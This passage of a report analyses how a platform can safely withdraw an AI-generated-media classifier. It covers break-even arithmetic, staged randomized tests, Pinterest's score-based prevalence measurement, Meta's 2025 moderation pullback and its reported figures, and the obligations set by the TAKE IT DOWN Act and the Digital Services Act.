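For the classifier that catches 80% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other uploads, about 290 of the 1,000 flagged posts will be targets. If user reports, provenance marks and spam rules catch 150 of those within a week, only the classifier would have caught the other 140. If labelling one of those 140 averts harm B and a wrong label does a quarter as much harm, labelling all 1,000 posts would have averted 140B of harm and caused about 178B.

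Timing can reverse that result. If the other defenses caught the 150 only after half of their views, an immediate label would also have averted half of those posts' total harm. That adds 75B and puts the labels ahead by about 37B. The platform therefore needs to record how many views each post had when another defense caught it.

### One action at a time

Removal should be the first use of the classifier to end because it needs the highest precision. For a random 5% of viewers, the platform demotes the posts it would have removed, and it keeps removing them for everyone else. If the results are good, it extends the change to all viewers. It then tests replacing demotion with a label, and finally tests dropping the label.

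The size of the test depends on how small a change the platform needs to detect. At the higher threshold, the classifier catches half of the 50,000 daily targets. If targets get as many views as other posts, ending removal without replacing it would double the targets' share of views from 0.25% to 0.5%. Reviewers would need to label about 9,400 random views from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.55% would take more than 300,000 labeled views per group.

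Pinterest found a cheaper method, which Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*. A language model labels a daily sample of the whole platform, which shows what share of views in each band of classifier scores goes to a category such as AI-generated images. The estimate for any experimental group is then

prevalence = Σ (share of the group's views in band b) × (rate of targets in band b)

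The first number comes from ordinary viewing logs, so a new experiment needs no new labels. Pinterest runs this on about 100 experiments a day.

One of those experiments tested the reverse of a withdrawal by adding a filter that hid posts above a certain score. In one category, prevalence fell from 3.6% to 2.9% when measured with fresh labels, and from 3.8% to 2.8% when estimated from scores. In a second category, the fall was 0.31 points by labels and 0.49 by scores. The scores overstated the filter's effect by about half in both categories, though sampling error may explain part of the gap. Score-based estimates would also miss an increase in low-scoring targets until the next recalibration. Platforms should therefore base the final decision to withdraw a classifier on fresh labels.

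Scores are more useful for spotting small changes. In another Pinterest experiment, one round of labels couldn't distinguish a prevalence of 3.83% from one of 3.67%. The score-based estimate was consistently lower in the treated group, and Xu and colleagues ruled out chance with a sign test, which counts the days on which each group has the lower estimate. If there were no real difference, the same group would be lower on all ten of ten days only about once in 500 trials. But the same people stay in each group, so a group that happened to like AI art more would also differ every day. Comparing the groups for ten days before the withdrawal would reveal such a difference.

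Assigning viewers at random also can't show how uploaders respond, because every uploader's audience includes people from both groups. Measuring deterrence still requires switching the classifier off across a region.

### Keeping harm visible

Reports and appeals are easy to count but can mislead during a withdrawal. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports at Pinterest, partly because some people don't report content they went looking for. Appeals fall when a platform takes fewer actions, even if the remaining actions are no more accurate.

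A random sample of views avoids both problems. Facebook (2019) explained that such a sample counts harmful posts that nobody reported, that reviewers wrongly left up, or that people saw before a reviewer reached them. But a post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views, so a sexual deepfake that 300 classmates saw will almost never appear, and complaints remain the main evidence for that harm.

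People need to check part of the sample because a language model's mistakes can look like a trend. At Pinterest, human reviewers label a random part of each day's sample. When the estimate jumps, the system labels the same posts again, and specialists examine the posts that moved the estimate most before anyone treats the rise as real.

A classifier that is too outdated for labelling can still help to choose the sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, picking posts partly by score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, about as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would. When they made the scores worse at separating violations from other posts, the margin of error grew by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

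Counting flags is a risky way to estimate how much synthetic media a platform hosts, because the classifier's error rates may differ even within one platform. At Pinterest, a picture in the art section and one in home decor may get the same score but have different chances of being AI-generated. A platform that no longer measures its error rates should stop publishing estimates based on flags.

### When to bring it back

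Before the first stage begins, while the results are still unknown, the team should write down the conditions for restoring the classifier. The table gives these conditions for the platform with ten million daily uploads.

| What changes | Evidence | What to restore |
|---|---|---|
| The false-positive rate falls | On old posts, f is below 1.6% for labels or 0.4% for removal, with t still at 80% | The mildest action that passes, then the next |
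| Generators stop adding marks, or marks stop surviving | The share of targets with a readable mark falls below a set level for two months | Labels |
| A disaster or election attracts fakes | Targets reach 5% of uploads about the event | Labels on those uploads, with an end date |
| One known fake spreads in many copies | A reviewer confirms the fake | Nothing; match the copies |
| Harm rises in the test group | Targets get more views than the calculation allowed for | The action just withdrawn |

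The break-even rule also sets the level of mark detection below which the platform should restore the classifier. Suppose the withdrawn classifier finds 60% of unmarked targets and wrongly flags 1% of other uploads. Its labels are worthwhile when more than about 41,500 of the 50,000 daily targets arrive without a readable mark, so the platform should restore them if marks catch fewer than 17% of targets.

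Matching is better than any classifier for a single known fake. Once a reviewer has confirmed the fake, software can compute its hash and remove every identical copy. If 10,000 copies arrive in a day, a classifier that catches half misses 5,000, and it also flags genuine posts. Fingerprints can also find cropped or compressed copies, though a reviewer should check those matches.

The standard for restoring an action should be stricter than the standard for withdrawing it. If a platform drops labels when their precision falls below 20% and restores them as soon as it rises above 20%, ordinary sampling error could switch them on and off every month. Requiring 30% for restoration would prevent most of this switching.

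Meta applies a related condition to its new AI enforcement systems. It compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys only those systems that consistently outperform current methods. After a platform withdraws a classifier, that condition alone would be too easy to meet, since the current method may catch very little, so the restored classifier should also pass the break-even test.

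### Meta's withdrawal in 2025

The best-documented withdrawal of automated moderation was Meta's, and it did not concern synthetic media. On January 7, Zuckerberg (2025) announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that Facebook and Instagram would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. Meta would still search proactively for illegal and high-severity content, such as child exploitation.

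Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of the millions of items the company removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. In response, Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many errors. It also raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

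The table shows what Meta reported afterward. Prevalence is the share of views on Facebook that went to violating content.

| Period | Mistakes | Harassment | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes halved | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down over 75% since the changes began | Little change | Rose |
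| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | Rose | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Little change, apart from a brief bug | Little change | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | Little change | 0.20–0.21% |

Violent and graphic content's share of views therefore roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026. The withdrawal caused some of that increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the changes made to reduce mistakes, and says the company took steps to limit it. But *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise largely to new reviewer training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), adjustments to proactive detection caused the fall at the end of 2025, and according to Meta's *Community Standards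 Enforcement Report* (2026), real-world events caused the latest increase. Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these causes.

The figures on mistakes are also hard to interpret because Meta was removing less. EMARKETER reports in *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* that Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million harassing posts, down from 7.9 million. Social Media Today objected at the time that if removals halve and accuracy stays the same, mistakes halve too. Precision is the better measure, and it went from 80–90% to a little over 90%. That could be a large improvement or almost none, and the two estimates may not cover the same removals.

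Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that, even at that precision, Facebook wrongly flagged 36.5 million items in the third quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 a day.

The effect of losing automation is hardest to judge for harassment. The harassment prevalence figure in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only posts that break the rules without further context, so it would miss a campaign of remarks that only the victim understands. User reports might not fill the gap, since people use reporting tools inconsistently, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

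Meta had no control group. If it had left the old systems running for a random 5% of users, it could have compared the two groups every quarter, and new reviewer training or a war would have affected both alike. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) shows that the company was already adjusting its detection of violent content on Instagram, so the "before" figures are not a clean baseline either. The case is good evidence that a very large platform can switch off error-prone systems without a sharp rise in harassment by its own measure. It is weak evidence about deepfakes, because their makers can change tools to suit a platform's defenses.

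### Duties that limit withdrawal

Since May 19, 2026, the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms that mainly host user-generated content to remove intimate images published without consent. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, a platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The depicted person or an authorized representative can file the request, which must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement that the depicted person didn't consent.

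The Act covers real images as well as realistic fakes, so a reviewer doesn't need to know whether a reported image is real or fake. A platform can switch off its deepfake classifier without violating the Act, as long as it keeps a complaint form, enough reviewers and a way to find copies. The FTC, which enforces the Act, suggests using hashes to stop removed images from returning and sharing the hashes with services that other platforms use. It is still uncertain how much effort counts as reasonable, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

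Withdrawing the classifier can still make the deadline harder to meet. Suppose it used to remove 2,000 sexual deepfakes a day before anyone complained, and half now lead to a removal request. At ten minutes each, the extra 1,000 requests would take about 21 eight-hour shifts a day. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, so if 1% of those requests ran late, the platform could face about $530,000 a day. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) tells victims where to report missed deadlines.

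The Act protects a platform from liability when it removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but provides no procedure for the uploader to object. A false request could lead a platform to remove a lawful picture, and copy matching would then remove copies of it across the site. A reviewer should check the request before anyone adds the hash to a shared list.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is broader. It imposes no general duty to monitor what users post, so it doesn't require a classifier. It does require hosting services to let people report illegal content. When they remove or demote a post or suspend an account, they must give reasons and say whether they used automated tools. All but small platforms must also accept complaints about a decision for at least six months, and can't leave the outcome to software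 alone.

These duties continue after the platform withdraws the classifier. The platform has to keep the model version, score and threshold behind each action for at least six months, or it won't be able to explain a removal that the old classifier triggered. People can also complain when the platform rejects their report. If a withdrawal leads to more reports and more rejections, the appeals team may get busier even though the platform removes fewer posts.

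Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks, such as threats to elections, every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and the Act lists prominent labels on deceptive synthetic media as one possible step. A platform of this size that stops using a classifier to label synthetic media should therefore be ready to show what protects users instead, and a randomized withdrawal would be good evidence. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

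### Signs of a failed withdrawal

Harm can move to a format that the remaining defenses don't cover. Suppose a platform replaces its video classifier with a cap on video uploads. The share of views going to synthetic spam videos falls, but the same accounts start posting still images and comments. The platform should sample every format from the start, including those the old classifier never scored.

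Private messages are harder to monitor because a sample of public views doesn't include them and an encrypted service can't read them. A rising share of reports about messages, or more takedown requests for images sent in them, may be the only warning. The FTC's guidance on the TAKE IT DOWN Act includes messages and livestreams among the places where a platform should offer a way to report.

Comparing test and control groups can also hide a failure. If spammers learn that the platform has stopped demoting their clips for some viewers, they may post more to everyone. Both groups then see more spam, and the difference between them stays small. The platform should compare each group's spam level with its level before the trial and with the level in a region where nothing has changed.

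Another sign is that harmful posts get more views before anyone acts on them. This can happen even if the number of removals stays the same, because user reports usually arrive after people have seen the post.

Finally, average prevalence can be misleading in the same way as average false-positive rates. If prevalence doubles from 0.5% to 1% in a language that accounts for 4% of views, the platform-wide figure rises only to 0.52%. A test large enough to judge the whole platform could easily miss that increase, so the platform needs separate samples for its smaller languages. It should restore the classifier in an affected language without waiting for the platform-wide figure to rise.
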